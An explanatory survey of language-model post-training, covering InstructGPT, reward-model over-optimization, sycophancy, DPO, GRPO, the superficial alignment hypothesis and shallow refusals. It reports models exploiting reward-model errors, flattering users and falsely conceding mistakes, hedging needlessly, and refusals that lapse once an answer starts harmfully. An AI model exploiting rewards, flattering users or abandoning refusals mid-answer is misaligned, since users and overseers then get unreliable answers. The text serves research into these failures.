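### What InstructGPT gained and where it failed

Raters preferred the answers of the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of GPT-3, with 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, raters preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time, or 71% of the time if GPT-3 was given a prompt with worked examples. Two of the researchers had competed to write that prompt, spending an hour each. InstructGPT also followed explicit constraints more often. Contractors who had supplied none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, so the ratings don't just reflect the taste of those who had.

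The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3 separately on about a million examples from each of two academic collections, FLAN and T0, to compare them with their own data. Raters preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. The test prompts came from OpenAI's customers, which favored InstructGPT because it was trained on such prompts, but they were also requests that people were paying to have answered.

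On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, such as summaries, GPT-3's answers included invented information 41% of the time and InstructGPT's 21%. The improvement came from supervised fine-tuning, and the reinforcement learning on human preferences that followed reversed part of it. OpenAI's announcement gave rates of 41.4% for GPT-3, 7.8% for the model after supervised fine-tuning alone, and 17.2% for InstructGPT. One possible reason for the increase is that raters liked fuller answers, which have more room for invention.

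InstructGPT did about twice as well as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a truthfulness test built from questions about common misconceptions, according to automatic scoring. In the conference version of their paper, Ouyang and colleagues thank two of the test's creators, Owain Evans and Stephanie Lin, for pointing out that these scores overstated the gain. Human raters found a small but significant improvement, except in the smallest model, which did slightly worse than GPT-3.

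InstructGPT wrote about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3 when the prompt asked it to be respectful. Without that request it was no better, and when asked for toxic text it produced much more than GPT-3 did. It did not improve significantly on tests of social bias. In a sense the toxicity results confirm that the training worked, since the model had become better at following instructions, including harmful ones. Ouyang and colleagues call this obedience perhaps the models' greatest limitation.

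Some errors came from what raters rewarded or never saw. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could predict this accurately and listed factors such as the cannonball's density. The researchers had told contractors to reward humility about uncertain matters, and the reward model had probably learned to favour hedging in general. InstructGPT also accepted false premises, as with the question about eating socks, and often failed at requests with several constraints, such as listing ten films made in the 1930s and set in France.

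The preferences came from a narrow group. Most of the contractors were English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and to save money, OpenAI had most comparisons judged by only one person each. Its researchers wrote the contractors' instructions and settled the doubtful cases. The customers whose prompts they used had joined through a waiting list that started with OpenAI's own employees. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge these limits and add that no single model can match everyone's preferences. Averaging the raters' preferences doesn't solve the problem, because the average view may be the wrong one to follow on a question that mainly affects a minority.

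### From InstructGPT to ChatGPT

In January 2022 OpenAI made the InstructGPT models the default for its paying customers, who had been able to test versions of them for more than a year. According to OpenAI, the deployed models were updated versions of those in the paper, trained on the same human feedback with a slightly different method, so the published measurements describe them only approximately.

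ChatGPT followed in November 2022. OpenAI started from a newer model in the GPT-3.5 series and adapted the same three stages to conversation. Trainers wrote whole dialogues, playing both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI combined these with the InstructGPT data, converted into dialogue form. Trainers then ranked alternative replies to train a reward model, and OpenAI used PPO to fine-tune the chat model against it. After ChatGPT's release, this method, which had relied on a few dozen contractors, became the usual way to make an assistant.

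### Over-optimizing the reward model

A reward model estimates what people prefer from a limited number of comparisons, so it scores some answers higher than people would. The more developers train a language model to raise its scores, the more it learns to exploit these errors. Researchers call this over-optimization. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

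In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of summarizers against an early reward model, each with a weaker KL penalty than the last. A little training improved the summaries, but raters liked them less and less with more training, until the summaries that the reward model scored higher tended to be worse.

Measuring the effect precisely would have required a huge number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT and treated its scores, which they called gold scores, as the truth. They had this model label 100,000 pairs of answers and used 90,000 of them to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against one of the smaller reward models and tracked the gold score.

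They optimized in two ways. One was PPO. The other, best-of-n sampling, leaves the language model unchanged: it writes n answers, and software keeps the one with the highest score. In both cases, the gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the small reward model's score continued to climb. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and R(d) = d(α − β log d) for PPO

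In these formulas, α reflects how fast the answers improve at first, and β reflects how strongly the reward model's errors reduce their quality. (This β is unrelated to the KL penalty.) For best-of-n, the curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the answers are no better than without optimization. The researchers worked out this formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000.

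Bigger reward models and more comparisons led to higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Using a larger language model didn't make over-optimization worse.

Random error alone can't explain the fall in quality. Suppose each score is the true quality plus random noise, and both vary equally. Choosing answers with high scores then selects for quality and noise equally, so half of any gain in the score is a real gain in quality, and quality never declines. It can decline only if the reward model's errors grow worse in unusual answers. Length is a plausible example. Longer summaries tend to be better up to a point, and a reward model that has learned to favor length without learning the limit will keep rewarding extra words.

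Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty, which was meant to prevent over-optimization, did no more than early stopping. With the penalty, training settled closer to the original model, but the gold score at any given distance from that model was no higher. They warn that this result may depend on their settings. A developer who can tell when quality starts to fall could therefore stop training at that point instead. But the reward model's score doesn't show the decline, so someone has to keep judging the answers.

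Researchers have also tried averaging several reward models, or scoring answers cautiously where the reward model is uncertain. According to Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, both can reduce the damage. Their own work addresses a practical question that Gao and colleagues had left open, namely how far a model can safely move from its starting point for a given amount of preference data. In a simplified mathematical model, they prove that the average gain in quality can't exceed roughly

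σ √( 2 min( K, log(pM) ) )

where K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread in quality among possible answers, and p is the share of them that are relevant to a given prompt. So the permitted distance should grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. If it is smaller, the developer wastes some of the data, and if it is larger, the extra training risks exploiting errors.

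Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. The best achievable quality rose in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. This quantity increases by only about 40% as M goes from 600 to 300,000. A plain logarithm fitted some of the results almost as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the diminishing returns. They have not yet tested the formula on real human preferences or on models that have been through full reinforcement learning.

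### Flattery

Over-optimization would occur even if raters never made a mistake. Separately, people may prefer answers that agree with them. The reward model then correctly learns a preference that makes the assistant less reliable. Researchers call the resulting behaviour sycophancy.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants gave an argument more praise if the user claimed to like it and less if the user claimed to dislike it. They often repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a poem, even though they could name the right poet when asked. When the user doubted an answer and asked whether the assistant was sure, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. Accuracy fell by up to 27% when the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer.

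To see whether human judgements were responsible, the researchers examined 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature affected the rater's choice. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. But even the strongest feature shifted the probability of a choice by only about six percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

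Sharma and colleagues then tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 popular misconceptions. It scored a convincing answer that endorsed the misconception above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because the flattering answer was the best-scoring of 4,096 attempts, and the reward model may have been rewarding detail and good writing. A correction that included an explanation usually scored higher than the flattering answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the flattering answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Human raters without internet access also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder, so collecting more of the same ratings probably wouldn't solve the problem.

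Preference training only partly explains why language models flatter users. Some forms of flattery increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but they were already present when it began, which suggests that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning also contributed. Using the same reward model to choose the best of several answers reduced two forms of flattery.

The researchers also tried a simple remedy. Before each conversation that the reward model scored, they added a short exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. With this addition, the reward model chose less flattering answers. Without it, on the hardest misconceptions, the model chose a flattering answer from 4,096 candidates about 75% of the time, whereas a perfect judge would have had to choose one only about 25% of the time.

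In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Users found that the new version praised almost anything they wrote, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI's pre-release checks had not included a test for flattery.

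More recent measurements suggest that ordinary preference data is only weakly biased towards agreement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to grade answers in three public datasets. They separated warranted agreement from flattery, since an assistant should agree with a user who is right. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus the share in which it was the less agreeable one.

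| Dataset | All comparisons | User makes a valid factual claim | User makes an invalid moral or interpersonal claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6% | +14.5% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6% | +14.2% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment | +1.5% | +4.1% | −2.3% |

In HH-RLHF, raters favoured agreement mostly where it was appropriate. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers to their own questions, they favoured it most when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. Community Alignment draws on raters from five countries and was designed to capture differences in values. Preferences evidently depend on who the raters are and what they think they are judging. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend checking preference data for such patterns and rebalancing it before training.

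They also studied automatic judges, which now do much of the rating. They picked 20 desirable qualities, such as empathy and supportiveness, that seemed likely to lead a judge to reward flattery, and trained a small model on the judge's scores. After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher when the judge's instructions emphasized these qualities than when they played them down. Emphasizing qualities chosen at random sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it. Across 14 finished models, placing a profile of the user just before the question increased inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points. This larger effect came from outside training, so better preference data could remove only some of the flattery that users encounter.

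### Preference training without a reward model

PPO takes a lot of computing power and is awkward to run. A developer usually has to keep four networks in memory: the model in training, a copy of the starting model, the reward model and the value function. In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford University introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs only the first two.

DPO starts from the same goal as the third stage of InstructGPT, a high reward minus a KL penalty. Mathematicians already knew which model achieves this goal best:

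π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Here π_ref is the starting model, and Z(x) is a number that makes the probabilities add up to one. In other words, the best model takes the original probability of each answer and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward. Solving the equation for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

Nobody can calculate Z(x) in practice, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But a comparison involves two answers to the same prompt, so Z(x) is the same for both and cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Substituting this reward into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss:

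L = −log σ( β log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) )

Suppose β is 0.1, and training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer by 5 and lowered that of the other answer by 3. The difference is 8, and multiplying it by β gives 0.8. This number, computed from the language model's own probabilities, replaces the difference between a reward model's scores. The loss is therefore 0.37, as it was for a reward model with scores of 1.2 and 0.4.

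DPO is about as simple to run as supervised fine-tuning, since it uses a fixed set of pairs and the model doesn't have to write anything during training. So the model gets no feedback on the new answers it would give as it changes. DPO also doesn't prevent over-optimization. Aouad and colleagues cite experiments in which quality rose and then fell under DPO and similar methods too.

### Rewards from automatic checks

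For some requests, a program can check whether an answer is right. It can compare a calculated result with the known solution, run tests on code, or count the words in a reply that was supposed to have fewer than a hundred. Developers now use such checks as the reward in reinforcement learning, in addition to preference training. This is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. OLMo 2, for example, went through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

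The change also simplified the algorithm. PPO's value function usually starts as a copy of a reward model, so developers still needed a reward model even when a program supplied the reward. A newer algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), does without the value function. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the group's average. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* reports that developers switched to GRPO for the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, so they needed no reward model at this stage.

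Suppose the model writes eight answers to a mathematics problem and two are correct. If a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. In the standard version of GRPO, each correct answer then gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about 1.7, and each wrong one gets about −0.6. Training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight answers are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Developers therefore need problems that their model can solve some of the time.

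A model can't pass a check of this kind through flattery, but the check covers only what someone has programmed it to test. A program could have confirmed that InstructGPT's summary of the job market had two bullet points, each with a hyphen and a full stop, but it would have missed that the first point was false. Developers still use human preferences because no such test exists for advice, explanations and most kinds of writing.

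### The recipe in Olmo 3

Olmo 3's developers published their data and code, so readers can see the whole training sequence. They first trained the version for general instructions on about 2.15 million conversations with supervised fine-tuning, compared with 13,000 prompts in InstructGPT's first stage. They then used DPO on about 270,000 preference pairs, followed by reinforcement learning.

*Alignment Pretraining* reused the first two stages with 150,000 pairs and gives a partial breakdown of them. Of these, 35,057 are about following precise instructions, 30,248 are based on real chatbot conversations, and 24,096 are about Python programming. Another 10,000 train the model to handle conversations with several turns.

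Much of this preference data no longer records anyone's preference. For the version of Olmo 3 that reasons before it answers, Ettinger and colleagues used a method called delta learning, in which a strong model writes the preferred answer and a much weaker model writes the rejected one. No one has to compare the two, because the developers assume that the stronger model's answer is better. The model being trained learns from the difference in quality, so the preferred answer needn't be perfect.

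*WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect which data a model was trained on, repeated all three stages on the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. Supervised fine-tuning went through the data twice. DPO went through the preference pairs once, with a learning rate 80 times lower, so each update changed the model far less. Reinforcement learning with GRPO ran for 450 steps at the same learning rate as DPO, with eight answers to each prompt.

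## How much fine-tuning changes in the model

Post-training uses a tiny share of the data that goes into a language model. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed that it also teaches the model very little. Under this "superficial alignment hypothesis", a model's knowledge and abilities are "learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and post-training teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". In other words, a base model can already write many kinds of text, including helpful answers, and post-training makes it produce those answers. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for post-training.

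A behaviour that took so little to add is not necessarily easy to lose. Concluding that it is requires a further assumption, which holds better for some behaviours than for others.

### A thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts with answers, about 750,000 tokens in total. They took 750 from websites where people had written good answers or stories, such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow. They wrote another 200 themselves and adapted the last 50 from a collection of academic tasks. The prompts varied widely, but the answers all had the tone of a helpful assistant. The researchers then fine-tuned LLaMa, a Meta base model with 65 billion parameters, on these examples, without preference training.

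Crowd workers compared the resulting model, LIMA, with others on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's answer equal to or better than the other model's 43% of the time against GPT-4, 58% against Google's Bard, and 65% against text-davinci-003, the OpenAI model that had supplied Alpaca's answers. Counting ties makes LIMA look closer to GPT-4 than counting only wins would.

When the researchers trained a smaller model on up to 16 times as many examples from Stack Exchange, ChatGPT's ratings of its answers stayed flat. The ratings rose when the training data had better answers or more varied prompts. LIMA's 1,000 training examples each had only one turn, and the model failed on 15 of 42 turns in test conversations. After the researchers added 30 dialogues to the training data, it failed on 1 of 46. Thirty dialogues are hardly enough to teach a model how to hold a conversation, so it presumably had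 most of that ability already.

The human comparisons are weaker evidence than they seem, because Gudibande and colleagues had found that raters easily mistake a confident style for quality. Such comparisons therefore favour a method that teaches style. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that LIMA was also less reliable than commercial products, and that an unlucky draw of tokens could produce a weak answer. Only 13 of its training examples dealt with harmful requests, and it responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts.

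### Where base and tuned models disagree

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared the predictions of tuned models with those of their base models. They had a tuned model, Llama-2-7b-chat, answer 1,000 requests by always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the request and the answer so far, and checked how high it ranked the token the tuned model had chosen. The base model ranked that token first at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. Two other pairs of models gave similar results.

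The models disagreed mostly on tokens that were matters of style or caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry". In an answer about the Chihuahua, they agreed on the breed's name and weight. They also disagreed less as the answer went on, and the KL divergence between them fell.

These figures understate how differently the two models behave, because the base model always had the tuned model's earlier words in its context. Even so, it would have chosen a different token about 45 times in a 200-token answer. A single early difference, such as a second question in place of "Thank", can lead to an entirely different text.

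Lin and colleagues then tested how much of post-training a prompt could replace. Their prompt contained a description of the assistant and three worked examples, 1,011 tokens in total, whereas Askell and colleagues had needed fourteen conversations. The example answers generally restated the question in a friendly way, then gave a detailed list and ended with a short summary. One example showed how to respond to a user who wanted to torture a friend. GPT-4 scored the models' answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness and factual accuracy, and ChatGPT scored their safety. The table gives the averages.

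| Base model | Simple template, no examples | Fixed prompt | Post-trained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

The prompt did better than post-training with the two stronger base models. Its three fixed examples also worked better than examples picked for each request from a collection of 800,000, which raised Llama-2-7B's score only to 3.72. This suggests that the style of the examples mattered more than their subject. But the judges were language models, which may reward style as human raters do. Lin and colleagues also say that programming, mathematics and work as an agent may still require tuning.

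### Training without instructions

Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, left out parts of the training that seemed essential. They first deleted the instructions from LIMA's examples, so the model trained only on answers. Hewitt recalls in a blog post about the work that he expected this to produce nonsense.

Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on answers alone, without the instructions, produced a model that followed instructions. In AlpacaEval's automatic comparisons, this model beat a copy trained on the full examples 43.3% of the time, where 50% would mean equal quality. The base model won 2.4% of the time. The results were nearly the same for an early OLMo model, whose developers had not deliberately included instruction data in its pretraining.

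Training on answers alone can't teach a model which answer belongs to which instruction, so the base model must already have learned that. Hewitt and colleagues tested this by comparing the probabilities a model gives to an instruction's own answer and to the answer to another instruction. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave the matching answer a higher probability 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% after instruction tuning. A base model can therefore match answers to instructions, but it gives still higher probabilities to other continuations, such as more questions. Training on answers raises the probability of answers in general, so the matching answer becomes the most probable continuation.

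Next they trained models on a single kind of text. The table gives the win rates of Llama-2-7B against its instruction-tuned copy.

| Training data | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4% |
| School mathematics problems | 23.7% |
| Poems | 22.9% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% |
| Recipes | 14.6% |
| Chess games | 2.1% |

The model trained on poems explained how the US states got their names when asked, instead of writing a poem. The model trained on chess answered almost everything with a chess game, perhaps because games nearly always open with one of a few moves.

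Finally, they did without training. Lin and colleagues had shown that few tokens need to change, but this doesn't make the change simple. A weak chess program might agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, and it could still be very hard to work out which of the others to change. Hewitt and colleagues therefore wrote three crude rules and multiplied their effect into the base model's probabilities:

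p(w|x) = p_base(w|x) · p_rules(w|x) / Z(x)

Here w is a possible next token, x is the text so far, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. One rule makes the answer more likely to end as it gets longer. Another makes fixed changes to the probabilities of 15 tokens, such as lowering the probability of a bracket used in the chat template. The last lowers the probability of any token the answer already contains. With these rules the base model won 24.4% of comparisons, and removing any one of them cut this to between 10.4% and 16.3%.

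None of the rules depends on what the instruction asks for, so at least part of the step from base model to assistant is simple. But 24.4% is about half the 50% that equally good answers would get, so instruction tuning also improves the answers in ways the three rules do not.

### The length of the shortest program

A thousand examples, a prompt and three rules are hard to compare with one another. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, proposed a common measure, the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task by using the model:

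C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score_T(P_θ) ≥ δ }

T is the task, δ is the target score, and θ stands for the model's weights. P is a computer program, len(P) is its length in bits, and P_θ is the program running with access to the model. Without the model, the program would have to contain everything needed for the task, and its minimum length would be C(T_δ). With the model, the minimum length is C(T_δ | θ). The difference, C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ), is the amount of information the model holds about the task. The hypothesis is then that many tasks would need a very long program without a pretrained model but need only a short one with it.

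Nobody can compute the minimum length, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues built many programs and recorded the length and score of each. Each program's length is an upper limit on the minimum, since a shorter program might score as well. Some programs contained a compressed prompt, some contained compressed training examples and first fine-tuned the model on them, and others contained extra weights made with LoRA. Standard software libraries did not count towards the length. The researchers tested SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, and two sizes of Olmo 3, using versions saved before Olmo 3's midtraining, which included instruction data.

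The base models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2%. IFEval tests instructions with constraints that software can check, such as a word limit. All the models reached their best scores on it with slightly more than 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes. A separate comparison in the same paper gives 25 million bits, about 3 megabytes, for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. That model takes up about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, which is several thousand times more than even the larger figure.

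Vergara-Browne and colleagues also applied their methods to networks with random weights. The best IFEval score they reached with a random network the size of the smaller Olmo 3 was 26.6%, compared with 68.5% after pretraining. With post-trained models, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made almost no difference. They conclude that pretraining makes high scores possible and that post-training greatly shortens the program needed to get them. They note that the post-training data included training examples for both tests, which may explain part of the effect of post-training.

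Some tasks required much longer programs. SmolLM3 reached its best score on GSM8K only with a program of about 50 billion bits, or 6 gigabytes, which is roughly the size of the model. Program length also doesn't reflect how much computation the program runs. A short program can contain a few hundred examples and use them to change every weight in the model. Program length therefore measures how much information a developer has to supply, not how much the model changes.

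### What more training adds

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, objected that the evidence came mostly from chat, where judges compare answers by preference. They fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral base models on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, programming, questions that take several steps, and instruction-following. The scores followed a power law,

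P ∝ D^(1/b)

where P is the score, D is the number of examples and b is a constant fitted to the results. Under a power law, every doubling of the data multiplies the score by the same factor. If b were 5, for instance, each doubling would raise the score by about 15% of its current value, so there would be no point at which a small set of examples was enough. The pattern was less regular for instruction-following than for mathematics and programming, which weakens the objection where the hypothesis matters most for assistants.

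The researchers also had GPT-4o sort the models' mistakes. Formatting errors fell quickly and levelled off after about 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts. Reasoning errors kept falling as the researchers added more examples. Raghavendra and colleagues leave open whether the models learned to reason better or to apply reasoning they already had.

They then compared two copies of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, one trained on LIMA's thousand examples and the other on a thousand mathematics problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of GSM8K problems and the mathematics copy solved 46.5%. When GPT-4o compared their answers to the same problems, it preferred the LIMA copy's 84.4% of the time and the mathematics copy's 0.24% of the time. A preference test like the one used for LIMA can therefore hide a threefold difference in accuracy.

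Vergara-Browne and colleagues replied that their definition includes a target score, so it doesn't require a few examples to bring a model to its limit. A program of 151 kilobytes brought the larger Olmo 3 to 78.4% on GSM8K, and their longest programs did little better. They accept that going much higher might take far more information. The reply makes the two sets of results compatible, since a short program can produce most of the gain while further data keeps adding to it. It also makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because its defenders can choose a target low enough for a short program to reach. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that they know of no principled threshold and instead report the whole range of program lengths and scores.

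Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to define "superficial" by where the change takes place. They counted as superficial whatever a model can gain from changes to only the last step, in which it selects a token. By that standard, learning to solve mathematics problems is more than superficial. Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that knowledge can already be present in a model even if changing the last step can't bring it out.

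In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. He also trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the right answer from a model's internal activity. The probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers did not, and on average post-training made the answers worse. Post-training helped with true and false statements that contained a negation. Several base models judged these badly until post-training corrected them, even though the probes identified the true statements almost perfectly in every model.

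Post-training mostly left the models' representation of the text unchanged and altered how they turned it into an answer, which fits the hypothesis. But in the two models for which Laubrock had versions from each stage of training, the change in judgements of authorship came from weights in the early layers, not at the end of the network.

Besides changing a model's tone, post-training can make it worse at predicting what people do. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026), base models predicted people's behaviour better than their post-trained versions did in almost every direct comparison. The differences were small on average, but they grew from one generation of Qwen models to the next. The post-trained models may do worse because they have learned to respond as an assistant rather than as an ordinary person would, even if they have lost no knowledge of people.

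### Refusals and the first few tokens

Language models can refuse harmful requests before post-training, although researchers had commonly assumed that they learn to do so only at that stage. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, gave three base models 100 harmful requests and counted answers that opened with phrases such as "I cannot" as refusals. On average, the base models refused 48% of the requests and the chat versions refused 90%. In two of the models, refusals seemed to depend on the same pattern of internal activity before and after post-training, so post-training probably strengthened something that was already there.

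Those two models, from the Qwen and Gemma families, came out after ChatGPT, so their pretraining text may have contained ChatGPT's refusals. The remaining model, LLaMA 1, is older. It also refused about half of the requests, but its refusals were short and blunt, and post-training seemed to change the mechanism more. A commenter on the post reports a refusal rate of 13% for Pythia, another older base model.

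A base model refuses harmful requests more often when its answer starts with a few words of refusal. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful requests to the base version of Llama-2-7B, and 68.6% of its answers were harmful. When they began each answer with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. For Gemma-7B it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Base models have learned from ordinary text that an answer that begins as a refusal usually continues as one. Post-training can therefore make a model appear safe by changing only the first few words of its answers.

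Qi and colleagues argue that this is largely what happens, and they call the result shallow safety alignment. To measure it, they took harmful requests together with harmful answers and compared a tuned model with its base model at each position k of the answer:

D_k = D_KL( π_tuned(· | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁) ‖ π_base(· | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁) )

Here x is the request, y₁ to yₖ₋₁ are the tokens of the answer before position k, and each π gives one model's probabilities for the next token. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports values for Llama 3.1 8B of about 1.8 near the start of an answer and 0.5 further on. If the start of an answer is harmful, the tuned model continues it much as the base model would.

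Lin and colleagues had seen the same decline with ordinary requests. It does no harm there because the base model is continuing an answer that has begun well and needs little correction.

One reason for the pattern is the training data. Qi and colleagues point out that people who write example answers don't start by helping with a harmful request and then refuse. During reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal never produces a harmful opening, so it can't learn to recover from one.

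The training loss may have the same effect. For each token in a training example, supervised fine-tuning raises the score of the right token by an amount proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model already gives it. Suppose a base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.05. The push is then proportional to 0.95. If the model gives a later word 0.99, because the refusal is already under way, the push is proportional to 0.01. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, turned this idea into a theorem for both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. If the base model gives every later token a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of its next-token probabilities at those positions, which determines how strongly training can change them, is smaller than

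C √(2ε)

where C limits how strongly the weights affect the scores. With ε at 0.01, this is about 0.14 C.

Real models are less certain than that. Lyu and colleagues measured two Llama base models on 256 harmful requests and found that the probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening, but they describe values of only around 0.5. At 0.5, the push is still about half of what it was at the start. The theorem thus explains why the model learns less from later tokens, but it doesn't show that the model learns almost nothing from them.

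Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, proves that the training signal concentrates on the positions where an answer's harmfulness is decided and vanishes after them. If the first sentence settles whether an answer is harmful, every continuation gets the same score, so training doesn't favour one over another. More training with the same objective would therefore not make refusals any deeper. The concentration extends beyond refusals. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, a different group, Qi, Qiu and colleagues, found that what distinguishes the preferred answer in preference data often lies in its early tokens.

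### Training that reaches further into the answer

Different training examples can change this. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful requests. Half the time, the training answer began with up to 100 tokens of a harmful response and then switched to a refusal, a combination people wouldn't naturally write. To preserve the model's other behaviour, they also trained it on ordinary requests paired with its own earlier answers. Afterwards, the model diverged much more from the base model at later token positions. Its win rate on AlpacaEval fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%, and several kinds of attack succeeded far less often.

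Bach and colleagues lowered the scores of tokens to which the base model still gave a higher probability than the tuned model did. Doing this while the model wrote its answer kept the divergence between 6 and 10 throughout, and the model's MMLU score fell by about one point. Most of the affected tokens were punctuation and formatting, so a high divergence doesn't by itself mean that a model is safer.

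*ShallowDefend* (2026) illustrates the same problem with a model that learns to write an assessment of the request and a decision before it replies. The model differs from its base model throughout the answer, but so does a version that the paper labels unaligned, because both begin with an assessment while the base model starts answering at once. In *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026) attribute shallow refusals to models rejecting requests without reasoning about why they are harmful.

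### Whether a small change is a fragile one

The evidence supports a modest version of the hypothesis. A developer has to supply little information to turn a base model into a passable assistant, though more training keeps improving it at tasks such as mathematics. But a short description can have a large and stable effect. The rule "never use the letter e", for example, takes up a few bytes but would change almost every English sentence. So the small amount of information doesn't show that the assistant's behaviour is fragile, in the sense that a change that shouldn't matter would remove it.

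Concluding that instruction-following is fragile because fine-tuning added little requires assuming that ordinary changes, such as new wording or harmless further training, work against the behaviour, and that nothing else in the model maintains it.

The results of Hewitt and colleagues count against that assumption for instruction-following in general. Training on poems or mathematics problems pushed base models towards following instructions, and the researchers conclude that it may be surprisingly hard to make models stop. If so many unrelated changes lead to the behaviour, one more is unlikely to remove it completely. This evidence is indirect, since they trained base models, not finished assistants. Their models also gave much worse answers than properly tuned ones, so a model might keep following instructions while the quality of its answers drops sharply.

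The assumption is more plausible for refusals. A base model will continue either a refusal or a harmful reply once it has begun, so whether a model refuses depends heavily on the opening words. Harmless training data consists mostly of answers that start by helping, which is the wrong way to start answering a harmful request. Refusals mostly survived further training when Qi and colleagues limited its effect on the first five tokens of the answer.

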